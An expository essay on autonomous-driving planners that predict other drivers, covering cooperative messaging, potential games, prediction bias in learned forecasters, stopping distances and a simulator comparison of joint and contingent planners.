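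CoSel treats another car's message as fact in two cases. If the car reports that it is stationary, the selector assumes it will stay there until its next message. If the car is moving but its plan ends in a stop, the selector assumes it will follow the plan and stay where it stops. A car can stay put or brake without anyone's cooperation, so neither message depends on what others do.

A plan that ends with the car still moving, however, works only if others let the car through, so CoSel uses it only as one input to a network that predicts several possible futures. If the ego vehicle in the merge announces that it will move in front of the other car, the other car's selector doesn't treat the merge as certain.

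A joint planner doesn't make this distinction, which seems more useful at junctions than in merges. In a merge, a driver who lets the ego vehicle in slows down without stopping, so even an offer to yield would be uncertain under CoSel's rule.

Cars that always wait for certainty could wait for each other forever, so CoSel also sets a passing order. The car with the earlier estimated arrival goes first, and an index number breaks ties. The other car treats the place where their paths meet as an obstacle until the first car has passed. The order can change if the car with priority can't move for 4 seconds.

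Li, Que and colleagues tested the effect of these messages in 46 simulated scenarios with several connected cars. Of 175 cars, 21 collided with a vehicle when they received no messages from the other cars, and 8 did when they received them. The reduction could plausibly be anywhere from about 1 to 14 collisions per 100 cars. On another set of scenarios, the complete system had slightly more vehicle collisions than its planner alone (7.0 against 5.7 per 100 cars) but hit far fewer fixed objects. All these tests assumed that messages arrived at every decision step, so the effects of delayed or lost messages remain untested.

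### False messages

The messages CoSel treats as most reliable would also be the most dangerous to fake. An attacker could broadcast that a car is stopping when it is about to enter the junction, and other cars might then drive into its path. A false report of an obstacle would probably do less damage, since it would mostly make cars slow down, but it could still block a road or cause sudden braking.

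Cars can check some claims against their own sensors. This works poorly for vehicles hidden behind a building or a lorry, where communication helps most. Digital signatures could show which device sent a message, but not whether the message is true.

False reports can also come from senders who don't want a crash. If the car with the earliest reported arrival goes first, a manufacturer could get its customers through junctions faster by making their cars report slightly early arrival times. The assumption of a shared objective would then fail again, because those cars would be using the system to pursue their own objectives. An operator would need to compare reported times with actual ones and penalise cars that regularly report arriving earlier than they do.

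### Potential games

Selfish drivers can also reach a stable outcome that minimises one common function. In a potential game, there is a function Φ such that, whenever one driver changes their action and the others don't, the change in Φ equals the change in that driver's own cost:

Gᵢ(new action) − Gᵢ(old action) = Φ(new action) − Φ(old action)

At the lowest value of Φ, no driver can reduce Φ by changing only their own action. They therefore can't reduce their own cost that way, so the outcome is a Nash equilibrium. A planner can find it by minimising one function over everyone's actions, without assuming that drivers care about each other.

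The merge table from the previous section has such a function:

| Φ | Other driver yields | Other driver keeps speed |
|---|---|---|
| Ego vehicle merges | 0 | 97 |
| Ego vehicle waits | 5 | 2 |

If the other driver yields, waiting instead of merging raises the ego vehicle's cost from 1 to 6 and Φ from 0 to 5. If the other driver keeps their speed, waiting instead of merging lowers the ego vehicle's cost from 100 to 5, and Φ also falls by 95. For the other driver, keeping their speed instead of yielding raises both their cost and Φ by 97 if the ego vehicle merges, and lowers both by 3 if it waits.

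Φ is lowest when the ego vehicle merges and the other driver yields. But it is also stable for the ego vehicle to wait while the other driver keeps their speed, because Φ is 2 in that outcome and would rise to 97 if only the ego vehicle changed its action, or to 5 if only the other driver did. Minimising Φ finds an equilibrium, but doesn't determine which equilibrium the other driver has in mind.

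Φ also differs from the total cost that a joint planner minimises. In the previous section's example of a driver who can open or close a gap, only that driver has a choice, so their own cost, 3 for opening the gap and 1 for closing it, serves as Φ. Minimising Φ correctly predicts that a selfish driver closes the gap, whereas minimising the total cost predicts that they open it.

### The symmetry that driving costs need

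Liu, Kolmanovsky and colleagues (2022), in *Potential Game-Based Decision-Making for Autonomous Driving*, give a recipe for costs that always produce a potential game. Each vehicle's cost has the form

Vᵢ = α × Vᵢ,self(uᵢ) + β × Σⱼ Vᵢⱼ(uᵢ, uⱼ)

where uᵢ is what vehicle i does. The first part depends only on the vehicle's own actions and covers things like speed and comfort. The second covers its interactions with others and must be symmetric, Vᵢⱼ(uᵢ, uⱼ) = Vⱼᵢ(uⱼ, uᵢ), so both vehicles in a pair bear the same cost from their interaction. The potential adds up all the individual parts and counts each pair once. *Real-Time Solution-Seeking for Game-Theoretic Autonomous Driving via Time-Distributed Iterations* (2026) relies on the same condition.

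The merge table has this structure. The ego vehicle's own cost is 0 for merging and 5 for waiting, and the other driver's is 2 for yielding and 0 for keeping their speed. Both also incur the same interaction cost, which is 100 for a collision, 0 if the ego vehicle waits and the other car keeps its speed, and 1 otherwise.

An equal collision penalty is a reasonable approximation for two similar cars, but much less so for a car and a cyclist. Suppose the penalty is 1,000 for the ego vehicle and still 100 for the other driver. If we go once around the four cells of the table, the cost changes of whoever switches add up to −900. The changes in any function Φ around a closed loop add up to zero, so no exact potential exists. Both equilibria remain in this small example, but the general guarantee no longer applies. Delay is often one-sided too, since a car that pulls out slowly holds up the driver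 behind without losing time.

Liu, Kolmanovsky and colleagues acknowledge that several equilibria may exist, and prefer the one with the lowest Φ because it takes everyone's costs into account. That is a good reason for the ego vehicle to aim for it, but not evidence that a human driver will. In some of their simulated lane changes, the other cars held their speed and direction instead of playing the game. The ego vehicle still moved over when it was safe, because it could find a gap without their help.

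### Fleets running the same software

A company that runs many self-driving cars can give them all the same cost function, so when two of them meet, the shared-objective assumption holds even without a radio link. The cars may still plan for different outcomes because their sensors detect different things.

Suppose two cars from one fleet approach a narrow stretch of road from opposite ends, and a parked van hides a pedestrian from car B but not from car A. Car A's joint plan has B braking for the pedestrian, so A goes first. Car B's joint plan doesn't include the pedestrian, and has B going first. Both plans minimise the same objective function, each for the scene its car can see, but together they send both cars into the narrow stretch at once.

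Small measurement errors can have the same effect when two cars will arrive at nearly the same time. If car A will arrive after 4.0 seconds and car B after 4.1, A has priority under the rule that the earlier car goes first. But if B overestimates A's arrival time by slightly more than 0.1 seconds, both cars go. At 50 km/h, a position error of about 1.5 metres is enough to cause this. Frequent replanning will often correct such a mismatch in time, as it did in most of the ALGAMES simulations described earlier.

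An exact tie can leave both cars stuck even if they have perfect information. In *Hardware-in-the-Loop Evaluation of Game-Theoretic Autonomous Driving*, Kataria, Yan and Liu (2026) ran the same potential-game controller on two one-tenth-scale cars whose paths crossed. When the starting positions matched, both cars yielded and stayed stopped. When one car started 1.2 metres from the crossing and the other 1.0 metre, they settled on an order.

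The way the controller handles ties may explain the standstill. It tries each combination of accelerations and keeps the first one with the lowest Φ. In a symmetric scene, "I go first" and "you go first" have the same Φ, so the controller keeps whichever it tries first. Each car runs the search with itself as the ego vehicle, so both cars brake if the search begins with the ego vehicle braking, and both would go if it began with the ego vehicle accelerating.

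Kataria and colleagues tested a different controller, which assigns each car the role of leader or follower. Their model cars collided when both were set as leaders. The researchers blame errors in the cars' estimates of position and speed, because one car gave way in simulation. But they report a minimum distance of 2.3 centimetres between the cars' centres in simulation, which looks like a collision too. The conflicting roles may therefore have been enough to cause the collision without any sensing error.

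The three cars in Ulm crossed in order, even though they didn't all use the same motion planner, because the server gave them compatible time windows. Cars without a server need another way to break ties using information they all have. CoSel does this with index numbers shared by radio. The rule that the vehicle on the right goes first needs no radio, and it works when two cars meet at a crossroads. It fails when four arrive at once, because each then has another car on its right.

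## Treating other drivers' behaviour as exactly known

The two fleet cars at the narrow stretch of road shared an objective, but each was still wrong about what the other would do. The other half of Hagedorn and colleagues' criticism is that joint optimisation implies the behaviour model for surrounding vehicles is exactly known. A planner can wrongly treat a driver's behaviour as exactly known even when it models the driver's motives correctly.

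"Exactly known" can mean four things: the planner's model has the right form, its parameters are right for this driver, the driver's reaction involves no chance, and the driver has seen the ego vehicle. Any of these assumptions can fail even if the other three hold.

### Four ways to be wrong about a driver

A model has the wrong form if it leaves out something about how people decide. For example, *When Humans Aren't Optimal* (2020) compared a model that treats drivers as rational apart from random errors with one in which they can misjudge risk. The second model predicted people's behaviour better, because drivers overestimated the chance that a traffic light would turn red and undervalued getting through. Suppose the ego vehicle follows such a driver towards a light. Its model has the driver's preferences right but assumes the driver judges the odds correctly, so it predicts that the driver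 will continue. When the driver brakes instead, the ego vehicle is following too closely.

A model of the right form can still have the wrong parameters. Suppose the driver in the merge always brakes to open a gap, as the planner expects. The planner assumes braking at 3 metres per second squared, which opens 6 metres in two seconds. But the vehicle is a loaded lorry that brakes at 1 metre per second squared, which opens only 2 metres. Willingness to yield is also a parameter, and Chen and colleagues mention earlier work on joint optimisation that assumes the planner knows how cooperative the other road user is.

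Another driver's behaviour can remain partly random even when the model's form and parameters are right. A commuter might pass the same slip road every day and let a merging car in on seven mornings out of ten, with no detectable pattern. A planner that puts the probability at 70% models this person perfectly, but if it then plans around the most likely outcome, it treats a 70% chance of being let in as a certainty.

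The driver may also not have seen the ego vehicle. Alert drivers generally need at least half a second to lift off the accelerator when the car ahead brakes, according to *MotionLM* (2023), which presents a forecasting network. Suppose the gap in the merge is 6 metres too short and the ego vehicle reaches the lane line three seconds after it starts to move over. A driver who begins braking after half a second, at 3 metres per second squared, opens the missing 6 metres with half a second to spare. A driver who looks at a phone for two seconds, then takes another half second to react, has opened less than 40 centimetres when the ego vehicle reaches the line. This driver may fully share the ego vehicle's objective and would have braked in time if they had been looking at the road.

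These errors need different remedies. Better data can improve the form of a model, and watching a driver for a few seconds may reveal their parameters. Neither removes chance, and the ego vehicle's sensors may not show where a driver is looking. Rhinehart and colleagues assume in their analysis that every road user can see everyone's position and only intentions are hidden, so their criticism of joint planning doesn't cover the driver with the phone.

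A joint planner can go wrong even with a perfect behaviour model if it uses the model to choose one possible scene and ignores the others. The commuter example also suggests that "exactly known" describes the problem slightly inaccurately.

### Conditioning on success

A planner becomes more optimistic still if it starts from the assumption that the ego vehicle reaches its goal. Suppose, as an illustration, that the other driver in the merge has a 30% chance of yielding. If they yield, the merge succeeds 95% of the time, and if they don't, it succeeds 5% of the time. In 100 attempts, 30 drivers yield and 28.5 of those merges succeed on average. The other 70 drivers keep their speed, and 3.5 of those merges succeed. Of the 32 successes, 28.5 involve a driver who yielded, so

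P(yield | success) = (0.30 × 0.95) / (0.30 × 0.95 + 0.70 × 0.05) ≈ 89%

This is a correct statement about merges that have already worked. It is a bad forecast for a merge that the ego vehicle has yet to start, because the driver's chance of yielding is still 30%. The calculation gives similar results for other starting values:

| Chance of yielding | Chance that the merge succeeds | Chance of yielding, given success |
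|---|---|---|
| 70% | 68% | 98% |
| 30% | 32% | 89% |
| 5% | 9.5% | 50% |

The distortion is greatest when the ego vehicle's success depends on what the other driver does. If the merge succeeded 95% of the time whatever the driver did, success would carry no information about the driver's behaviour, and the estimate would stay at 30%. Conditioning on the goal therefore does little harm on an empty road but a lot in dense traffic, where engineers most want a planner that accounts for other drivers' reactions.

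A planner can use a goal without making this mistake. *PRECOG* (2019) introduced a forecasting method in which giving one road user a goal changes the forecasts for the others. The method plans that road user's decisions and draws the others' decisions at random from the model, so the samples can still include an unwilling driver.

The problem also arises outside driving. *Addressing Optimism Bias in Sequence Modeling for Reinforcement Learning* (2022) notes that most work on planning with sequence models, which generate a series of actions and outcomes, has dealt with settings where nothing happens by chance. In such settings, an action that led to success once will do so again, so conditioning on success is harmless. The paper adds that these methods struggle in driving, where the same action can have several outcomes.

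### The joint objective of Rhinehart and colleagues

Rhinehart and colleagues wrote down a joint planner's objective in a form that shows how the goal competes with the forecast. The planner looks for the scene x, a set of future positions for every vehicle, that maximises

L(x) = log N(e; g, I) + log δ(x) + log q(x | o)

The first term is the goal likelihood. It is highest when the ego vehicle's final position e is at the goal g, and it falls off as a bell curve with a variance of one in each direction. In the second term, δ(x) is 1 if the scene satisfies the constraints, such as a ban on collisions, and 0 otherwise. The logarithm of 1 is zero and the logarithm of 0 is minus infinity, so this term rules out forbidden scenes and has no effect on the others. The last term is the log probability that a learned behaviour model q assigns to the whole scene, given the ego vehicle's observations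 o.

Apart from a constant, the first term equals −d²/2, where d is the ego vehicle's final distance from the goal. If waiting leaves the car 3 metres short, the penalty is 4.5. Now suppose there are only two acceptable scenes. In one, the other driver yields, with probability p, and the ego vehicle merges and reaches its goal. In the other, the driver keeps their speed, with probability 1 − p, and the ego vehicle waits. The planner prefers the first scene if

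log p > log(1 − p) − 4.5

which is true whenever p is above about 1.1%. The planner counts on the other driver to yield unless the chance of that is roughly one in a hundred or less.

The threshold depends heavily on how far short of the goal the ego vehicle stops. These figures, like the 3 metres, are illustrations and don't come from Rhinehart and colleagues:

| Distance short of the goal after waiting | Penalty | Planner counts on a yield if its probability is above |
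|---|---|---|
| 1 m | 0.5 | 38% |
| 2 m | 2 | 12% |
| 3 m | 4.5 | 1.1% |
| 4 m | 8 | 0.03% |

In the earlier merge table, merging was worthwhile only if the other driver had a better than 95% chance of yielding. That threshold came from weighing the collision against the delay. In the joint objective, the severity of a collision does not affect the threshold, because the constraint excludes collisions before the options are compared.

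A wider bell curve would make the planner more cautious. With a standard deviation of 3 metres instead of 1, the penalty for stopping 3 metres short would be only 0.5, and the threshold would rise to 38%. An engineer could tune the planner by widening the curve, but the standard deviation specifies how precisely the car should reach its goal, not whether a particular driver will brake.

The two-scene calculation also simplifies what q measures. Rhinehart and colleagues' model forecasts 30 future positions for each vehicle, or 120 coordinates for two vehicles, and q is a probability density over all of them. It is higher where the model's forecast is more precise. If the forecast's spread were 10% narrower for every coordinate in one scene than in another, the peak density of the first would be about 300,000 times higher, even if both kinds of scene were equally common. This could make the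 planner more or less cautious, depending on which scenes the model forecasts most precisely.

The joint planner can also select early behaviour by other drivers because it suits the ego vehicle's later plan. The model q builds a scene one step at a time, and each vehicle's next position depends only on what has already happened, but the planner optimises everyone's positions at once. It can therefore choose a scene in which another driver slows down before the ego vehicle has given any sign of moving over, because that helps the ego vehicle reach its goal several seconds later.

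Rhinehart and colleagues call this planner overconfident. Their own method uses the same three terms but averages them over the other drivers' random choices. They compared the two in a simulator experiment, which the next section covers.

### Observing a merge and deciding to merge

Many planners use a forecasting network to predict how another driver would respond to a given ego plan, rather than choosing that driver's trajectory themselves. *Identifying Driver Interactions via Conditional Behavior Prediction* (2021) trains a network to answer the question "If I take action X, what will agent B do?" The training data can reintroduce the optimism of joint planning, which this approach appears to avoid.

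Suppose researchers record 100 encounters like the merge. In 30 of them, the driver in the next lane slows for their own reasons, and in 27 of those the merging driver sees this and goes in front. In the other 70, the driver in the next lane keeps their speed, and the merging driver goes in front in only three. The other driver therefore slows in 27 of the 30 recorded merges, or 90%. A network trained on these recordings will learn to associate merging with the other driver yielding.

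If the ego vehicle tried to merge in all 100 encounters, 30 drivers would slow as before. Some of the other 70 would brake when they saw it moving over, but the recordings can't show how many, because people rarely tried to merge in front of those drivers. The 90% figure reflects how well the people who merged judged when to do it.

Statisticians distinguish between observing an action, as in P(reaction | merge), and intervening to bring it about, as in P(reaction | do(merge)). A planner needs the second, but Tang, Zhan and Tomizuka (2022) argue in *Interventional Behavior Prediction* that networks trained to predict other drivers' reactions learn the first. In effect, such a network predicts what a driver would do if told the ego vehicle's plan in advance.

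Tang and colleagues demonstrated the difference with two simulated cars, each 15 metres from the point where their paths crossed. The human-driven car was travelling at 8 metres per second and the robot car at 5, so the human would normally go first. Both followed a standard car-following rule with random variation. The researchers then considered a plan in which the robot accelerated hard to 10 metres per second, and compared two forecasts of what the human would do over the next two seconds. The first was based only on runs where the robot, following the rule, happened to move that way. For the second, they forced the robot to follow the plan.

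In the first forecast, the human always yielded and the cars never collided. When the robot carried out the plan, the human sometimes didn't yield, and when it did, it started braking much later than forecast. The plan was deliberately aggressive and the human was simulated with a formula, so the example shows that the error can be dangerous but not how large it is in ordinary traffic.

### Testing a real forecasting network

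Tang and colleagues also looked for the error in Trajectron++, a well-known forecasting network that can take the ego vehicle's future trajectory as an input. They split that trajectory into three two-second segments and measured how much each one improved the forecast of other road users' motion over the first two seconds. A driver can't react to something the ego vehicle hasn't done yet, so the second and third segments should not improve that forecast.

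The later segments of the trajectory contributed about 40% of the total improvement in the forecast of where each road user would be after two seconds. When Tang and colleagues blocked the channel that gave the network the whole trajectory at once, that contribution fell to practically zero.

The average effect was small, at about one centimetre for each later segment. But most of the recorded scenes probably involve little interaction, so the average is a poor guide to the effect in tight merges. Tang and colleagues acknowledge that they could not measure the safety consequences without letting a planner drive.

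Ordinary accuracy tests can reward the flaw. The original version improved on a network that ignored the ego plan by 13.4% on a measure of the probability given to what really happened, compared with 4.8% for the corrected version. The corrected version had slightly less error in the final position. *MotionLM* reports a more consistent pattern in its own network. Its main accuracy score rose by 8.2% when the network was given the ego vehicle's entire future, and by 3.7% when it was given only the part that had already happened at each step. The paper attributes the larger gain mostly to forecasts that would make no sense as reactions.

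Its example is a self-driving car stopped behind another car. In recordings, when the car behind moves forward, the car in front has nearly always moved first. If the self-driving car plans to move forward, a network given the whole plan may therefore forecast that the front car will pull away, and rate driving into the space that the front car occupies as safe.

### Reactions in the right order

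The usual remedy is to build the forecast step by step, giving the network only what everyone has done so far, so the car in front can't respond to a move that the car behind has not yet made. *Tree-structured Policy Planning with Learned Behavior Models* (2023) formalises this as causal consistency, which requires that if two ego plans are identical up to a certain moment, the forecasts for other road users are also identical up to that moment. In the merge, "signal, then move over" and "signal, then drop back" must produce the same forecast while the ego vehicle is only signalling.

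*Conditional Prediction by Simulation for Automated Driving* (2025) raises a different objection to giving the network a complete plan. If the plan is fixed in advance, the car can't change it in response to the forecast, although a real car would replan. The paper instead simulates the scene step by step, so both the plan and the forecast can change at each step.

*Chatting about Conditional Trajectory Prediction* (2026) does not adopt these remedies in one of its settings, which assumes that the forecasting network has the ego vehicle's planned motion for the entire forecast period.

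A network can forecast events in the right order and still learn a false connection between them. Suppose the traffic three cars ahead starts to brake. The driver in the next lane slows because of it, and a merging driver takes the gap. If the network's input leaves out the traffic ahead, the network may learn that drivers slow when someone moves over. *MotionLM* acknowledges that such hidden common causes prevent its network from learning true cause and effect from recordings. An earlier planner, in *Interactive Decision Making for Autonomous Vehicles in Dense Traffic* (2019), treated the ego vehicle as the cause of any change from what the driver would have done in its absence. The paper concedes that a driver may be reacting to a car three places ahead, but considers the simplification useful.

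Learned forecasts can also err in the other direction. *Conditional Predictive Behavior Planning with Inverse Reinforcement Learning for Human-like Autonomous Driving* (2022) reports that when its network was given different ego plans for the same scene, the forecasts for other vehicles sometimes did not change, and some plans collided with the forecast paths. A planner that relied on such forecasts would be too cautious.

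Experiments on the road could supply the missing evidence. At moments when a test car could still safely pull back, its operators could randomise whether it starts to move over and record how often other drivers make room. The car would then be no more likely to start merging when drivers were slowing anyway. But Tang and colleagues regard such experiments as expensive and dangerous, and no responsible operator would randomise the risky merges, where the evidence matters most for planning.

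### Recordings that end safely

Driving datasets have a similar bias, because almost every recorded drive ends without a crash. A network trained on them learns about dangerous situations mainly from cases where somebody braked or swerved in time. *Breaking survivorship bias in driving world models* (2026), from the University of Wisconsin–Madison, tested how this bias affects world models, which are networks that generate video of what would happen if the car followed a given trajectory.

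The researchers took dashcam footage of 100 real crashes and gave two existing world models, Vista and GEM, a single frame from shortly before each impact, along with the car's actual trajectory. Given a frame from half a second before the crash, Vista generated a collision in 9% of cases and GEM in 12%. The researchers' own model, trained on accident videos as well as ordinary driving, did so in 86%.

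In the scenes where the model wrongly avoided a collision, other road users sometimes sped up, changed direction or vanished. More often, the generated car left the trajectory it was supposed to follow, or the gap between the vehicles stopped closing. Those two failures accounted for nearly two-thirds of all the scenes for both Vista and GEM. The result is good evidence that training on safe drives makes a model predict safe outcomes too often, but only some of those errors involve other road users making room.

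The optimism also affected decisions. In six trials, the researchers moved a pedestrian dummy across the path of a van and used each model to choose between braking and driving on at moments taken from the recordings. Once the dummy had started to cross, Vista's videos led to braking only 30% of the time, while the new model always led to braking. But the new model also led to unnecessary braking at 10% of the moments before the dummy moved, and it generated false collisions for 8% of ordinary clips from the accident collection, compared with 2% for the older models. A few false alarms seem acceptable in exchange for recognising nearly all the real crashes, although a car that often brakes unnecessarily creates risks for the traffic behind it.

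### Does a penalty for departures solve the problem?

Defenders of joint planning can reply that a good joint planner does not assume it can control other drivers. Interactive Joint Planning, for instance, penalises departures from the forecast, which Chen and colleagues interpret as penalising the self-driving car for forcing another road user off their expected path.

The penalty does help, because it is lower for a gentle reaction than for a violent one, and drivers are surely more willing to lift off the accelerator than to brake hard. A planner with a large penalty will therefore avoid many of the least believable scenes. But the penalty does not estimate how likely a reaction is.

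In the earlier toy merge, with ηₑ = 5 and ηₒ = 1, the planner's solution was to merge while the other car dropped back 5 metres, at a penalty of 25. If that penalty were a negative log probability, like the last term in Rhinehart and colleagues' objective, dropping back would be e²⁵, or about 72 billion, times less likely than keeping to the forecast. The planner merges anyway, because the total is 30 for merging and 60 for waiting. Nobody would accept those odds in a real merge, so the penalty can't sensibly be read as a probability, and the planner has no other measure of how likely the other car is to drop back.

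The cost is also the same for very different drivers. Suppose two cars have moved identically so far, but one driver is watching the ego vehicle and the other is reading a message. The planner's forecasts for the two cars are the same, so it assigns a cost of 25 to either driver dropping back 5 metres. The objective also has no term for the case where the driver doesn't drop back. If the driver drops back 5 metres 60% of the time and not at all the other 40%, the planner still computes a cost of 30 for merging.

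Raising ηₒ makes the planner more careful around every driver. A value high enough to protect the ego vehicle from the driver reading a message would also stop it from merging in front of the driver who is waiting to let it in.

Chen and colleagues recognise much of this. They propose training the forecasting network and the optimiser together, so that the adjusted trajectories match what people did in recordings. That would probably make the penalties more realistic, but it would not by itself give the probability of a reaction to a merge that the ego vehicle chose, because the recordings show reactions to merges that human drivers chose.

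### Prediction errors inside driving networks

Many recent planners are networks that don't output a forecast, which makes it hard to tell whether a wrong forecast caused a bad plan. In *What Probing Reveals about Autonomous Driving*, Jeon, Kim and colleagues (2026) looked for hidden forecasts in two such networks, one that learned to imitate recorded drivers and one that learned by trial and error in simulation. They also examined SMART, a network that forecasts the movements of many vehicles at once, and treated one of those vehicles as the ego vehicle. They trained simple classifiers, called linear probes, to read from a network's internal numbers where a nearby car would be one to four seconds later.

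Jeon and colleagues then examined simulated drives that ended in a collision. In the imitation network, the signal for the area close to the car became clearly stronger only in the last second, which they judge too late to avoid the crash. At 50 km/h, the car covers 14 metres in that second. The network trained by trial and error showed a similar pattern, but it crashed so rarely that the evidence is limited. Both networks seem to have detected the dangerous vehicle late, which is a different error from predicting that it would yield.

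To test whether the forecasts affect the plan, the researchers changed the forecasts directly. In most cases, they altered the network's internal numbers for another vehicle so that its forecast path crossed the ego vehicle's. In the rest, they replaced a wrong forecast with the right one. They used a second probe to see whether the network's plan for the ego vehicle changed.

| Network | Cases in which the plan changed | Share |
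|---|---|---|
| Imitation | 36 of 59 | 61% |
| Trial and error | 37 of 58 | 64% |
| SMART | 40 of 64 | 63% |

The researchers changed the forecast instead of just observing it, so their results are fairly strong evidence that internal forecasts influence plans. The results are weaker evidence that correcting a forecast makes a car safer, because only 34 of the 181 cases involved correcting an error, and the researchers read the new plans with a probe instead of having the car carry them out. The probes also divide the surroundings into squares 12.5 metres wide, which is too coarse to show whether another driver has opened a 6-metre gap.

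In more than a third of cases, the plan didn't change. Jeon and colleagues found that plans sometimes stayed close to what the human driver did even when the forecast was poor, so a network may drive well for reasons unrelated to its forecasts. A network may also depend on other cars in ways that make no sense. When the researchers removed all other vehicles from the simulation, the networks trained by imitation and by trial and error left the road more often, although an empty road should be easier.

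## How the wrong assumption leads to a collision in simulation

Defenders of joint planning can reply that the ego vehicle replans several times a second, so it can change course if the other driver doesn't slow down. On this view, a wrong assumption about another driver only makes the ride a little less comfortable.

Replanning often corrects the wrong assumption in time. In the ALGAMES merges described earlier, two simulated cars each planned to let the other go first, and they resolved the mismatch within 0.2 seconds. Replanning fails when the ego vehicle detects too late that the other driver won't yield.

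### The last moment to stop

Suppose the ego vehicle is travelling at 10 metres per second (36 km/h) and is about to turn across the path of an oncoming car. It takes half a second to respond, then brakes hard, at 6 metres per second squared. It travels 5 metres during the delay and 10² / (2 × 6), or about 8.3 metres, while braking. It therefore needs 13.3 metres to stop, a distance it would cover in 1.33 seconds at its current speed. If it detects the oncoming car's refusal to yield less than 1.33 seconds before it would reach the conflict point, where the two paths meet, no new plan can stop it short of that point.

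The latest useful warning is the delay plus v / 2a, where v is the speed and a is the braking rate, so it grows with speed:

| Speed | Distance needed to stop | Latest useful warning |
|---|---|---|
| 5 m/s (18 km/h) | 4.6 m | 0.92 s |
| 10 m/s (36 km/h) | 13.3 m | 1.33 s |
| 15 m/s (54 km/h) | 26.3 m | 1.75 s |
| 20 m/s (72 km/h) | 43.3 m | 2.17 s |

Replanning more often barely changes these figures. Going from ten plans a second to twenty cuts the delay by at most 0.05 seconds, or half a metre at 10 metres per second, and the braking distance is still 8.3 metres.

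A late plan can still reduce the harm. If the ego vehicle sees the refusal one second before the conflict point, it can slow to about 6.3 metres per second by that point. But it arrives only about a tenth of a second later than it would without braking, and in that time an oncoming car at 10 metres per second moves roughly one metre. Once the ego vehicle has missed the last moment to stop, the outcome no longer depends on its brakes alone. A crash still isn't certain, because the ego vehicle might swerve or the other driver might brake. Benciolini, Fink and colleagues (2024) present a planner for this situation in *Safe and Non-Conservative Trajectory Planning for Autonomous Driving*. They write that "no safety guarantee can be given" if other road users don't move as anticipated, and in that case their planner switches to minimising the probability of a collision.

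### Why the refusal shows up late

A driver who is going to yield looks like one who isn't until the yielding driver brakes. After half a second of braking, their positions still differ by less than 40 centimetres, as in the earlier example of the distracted driver. If yielding drivers at a certain junction usually start to brake 1.5 seconds before the conflict point, and the ego vehicle needs 0.3 seconds of watching to be confident that this driver hasn't, it has 1.2 seconds left, which is too little at 10 metres per second.

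Joint optimisation adds a further problem because the planner also chooses the other car's trajectory. Unless its engineers have built in a reaction time, the planner can have that car brake at once. Suppose both cars are travelling at 10 metres per second and will reach the conflict point together. The planner can still find a collision-free plan when the other car is 8.3 metres, or 0.83 seconds, from that point. The ego vehicle lost its own chance to stop half a second earlier, and every new plan since then can look safe while depending entirely on the other driver to brake.

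New observations change the forecast but don't necessarily change the plan. In one example in the previous section, the plan chosen under the joint objective still depended on the other driver yielding as long as the chance of that was above about 1%.

Some game-theoretic planners can't replan quickly. *Effective Game-Theoretic Motion Planning via Nested Search* (Engle, Zhitnikov and colleagues, 2025) presents a method that finds the equilibrium with the lowest overall cost, but takes seconds to do it. The method therefore computes a solution once and carries it out without replanning at every step. At 10 metres per second, a car travels 20 metres during a two-second calculation, which is longer than its stopping distance. Engle and colleagues also acknowledge that the chosen equilibrium may favour some vehicles and give the others a reason to defect.

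Tests of planners that aren't joint show that late correction is a general problem. Li and colleagues measured how early *CoSel*, the trajectory selector described above, flagged the conflict in each of 30 simulated scenarios. With only the car's own detections, it first flagged a conflict a median of 1.2 seconds before the expected overlap, and it missed five conflicts. With a roadside sensor, the median was 1.6 seconds and it missed three. Some of this lateness is deliberate, because the selector keeps the planner's choice for as long as braking later would still work. But 14 of 17 collisions happened even though the selector had already intervened during the last three seconds.

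Hu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Closed-Loop Refinement and Execution for Learned Driving Planners*, added a layer that repeatedly re-optimises a driving network's trajectory against the predicted movements of other road users. Over 220 simulated routes, collisions fell from 117 to 97. The cars also got further along their routes, so collisions per distance driven fell by more, roughly a third.

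### The experiment behind "fatal errors"

The "fatal errors" mentioned in the review by Hagedorn and colleagues are near-collisions between simulated cars. The review cites only the 2021 study by Rhinehart and colleagues for them. "Fatal" may have the loose sense that programmers use for an error that ends a program.

Rhinehart and colleagues built three tasks in the CARLA simulator, each with one other car. In the first, the ego vehicle has to turn left across the path of an oncoming car that may or may not yield. In the second, it has to move into the left lane to overtake a car that may let it past or speed up to keep it from passing. In the third, it has to turn right from a stop sign into a lane where another car may or may not make room.

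A hand-written script controlled the other car. The ego vehicle first showed its intention by entering the junction or the left lane. The other car then either made room or didn't. If it didn't and the ego vehicle kept going, the two cars nearly collided. Each task had one location for training and three for testing. Each planner drove ten times at each test location, for 30 runs per task and 90 in total.

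The joint planner and the contingent planner used the same trained network to forecast how both cars would move. The joint planner searched for the best combination of trajectories for the two cars. The contingent planner averaged over the other car's possible reactions and let the ego vehicle's later moves depend on them. A third, deliberately cautious planner chose one fixed path for the ego vehicle and ignored the ego vehicle's influence on the other car. All three replanned after every step, so the experiment also tests whether replanning can make up for the joint planner's wrong assumption.

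The researchers counted how many times out of 30 each planner reached its goal, and how many times it did so as quickly as an expert and without a near-collision. Each cell below shows the first count, then the second.

| Planner | Left turn | Overtaking | Right turn |
|---|---|---|---|
| Joint | 30 / 9 | 29 / 12 | 23 / 9 |
| Cautious, fixed path | 30 / 0 | 30 / 0 | 30 / 0 |
| Contingent | 29 / 28 | 27 / 27 | 27 / 27 |
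| MFP | 30 / 9 | 16 / 9 | 9 / 9 |
| Ignores the other car's future | 30 / 16 | 10 / 8 | 15 / 2 |

A test that recorded only whether the car arrived would not have revealed the problem. By that looser standard, the joint planner succeeded 82 times out of 90 and the contingent planner 83 times. By the stricter standard, the joint planner succeeded 30 times and the contingent planner 82 times.

The paper's text says that the joint planner always reached its goal, but the table shows that it failed once when overtaking and seven times when turning right. The text also says that the joint planner always tried to finish quickly and had a near-collision every time the other car didn't yield. The table doesn't show this directly, because a run can miss the stricter standard by being either slow or dangerous. But the joint planner was designed to finish quickly, so near-collisions probably account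 for most of the 52 runs in which it reached its goal but missed the stricter standard.

The forecasting network's training recordings included drives in which the other car refused to yield and the ego vehicle kept going anyway. Both planners used this network's forecasts, and the contingent planner handled refusals well. This is good evidence that the joint planner failed because of how it used the forecasts.

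The results for MFP, an earlier forecasting network by Tang and Salakhutdinov, support the same conclusion. Rhinehart and colleagues had it produce five possible futures for each car, scored all 25 pairs, and had the ego vehicle follow its trajectory from the best pair. Their version of MFP therefore also chose the other car's trajectory, and it met the stricter standard in 9 of 30 runs in each task. They had to modify the network heavily and train it separately for each task, so its low arrival rates may be weak evidence about the original method.

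### How much weight the experiment can bear

The comparison between the joint and contingent planners is the cleanest available, but the contingent planner differs in two ways: it allows for several reactions, and it can branch later. A planner that averaged over reactions but still committed to one fixed path would help separate the two effects. The cautious planner is similar to this, but it also differs in other ways.

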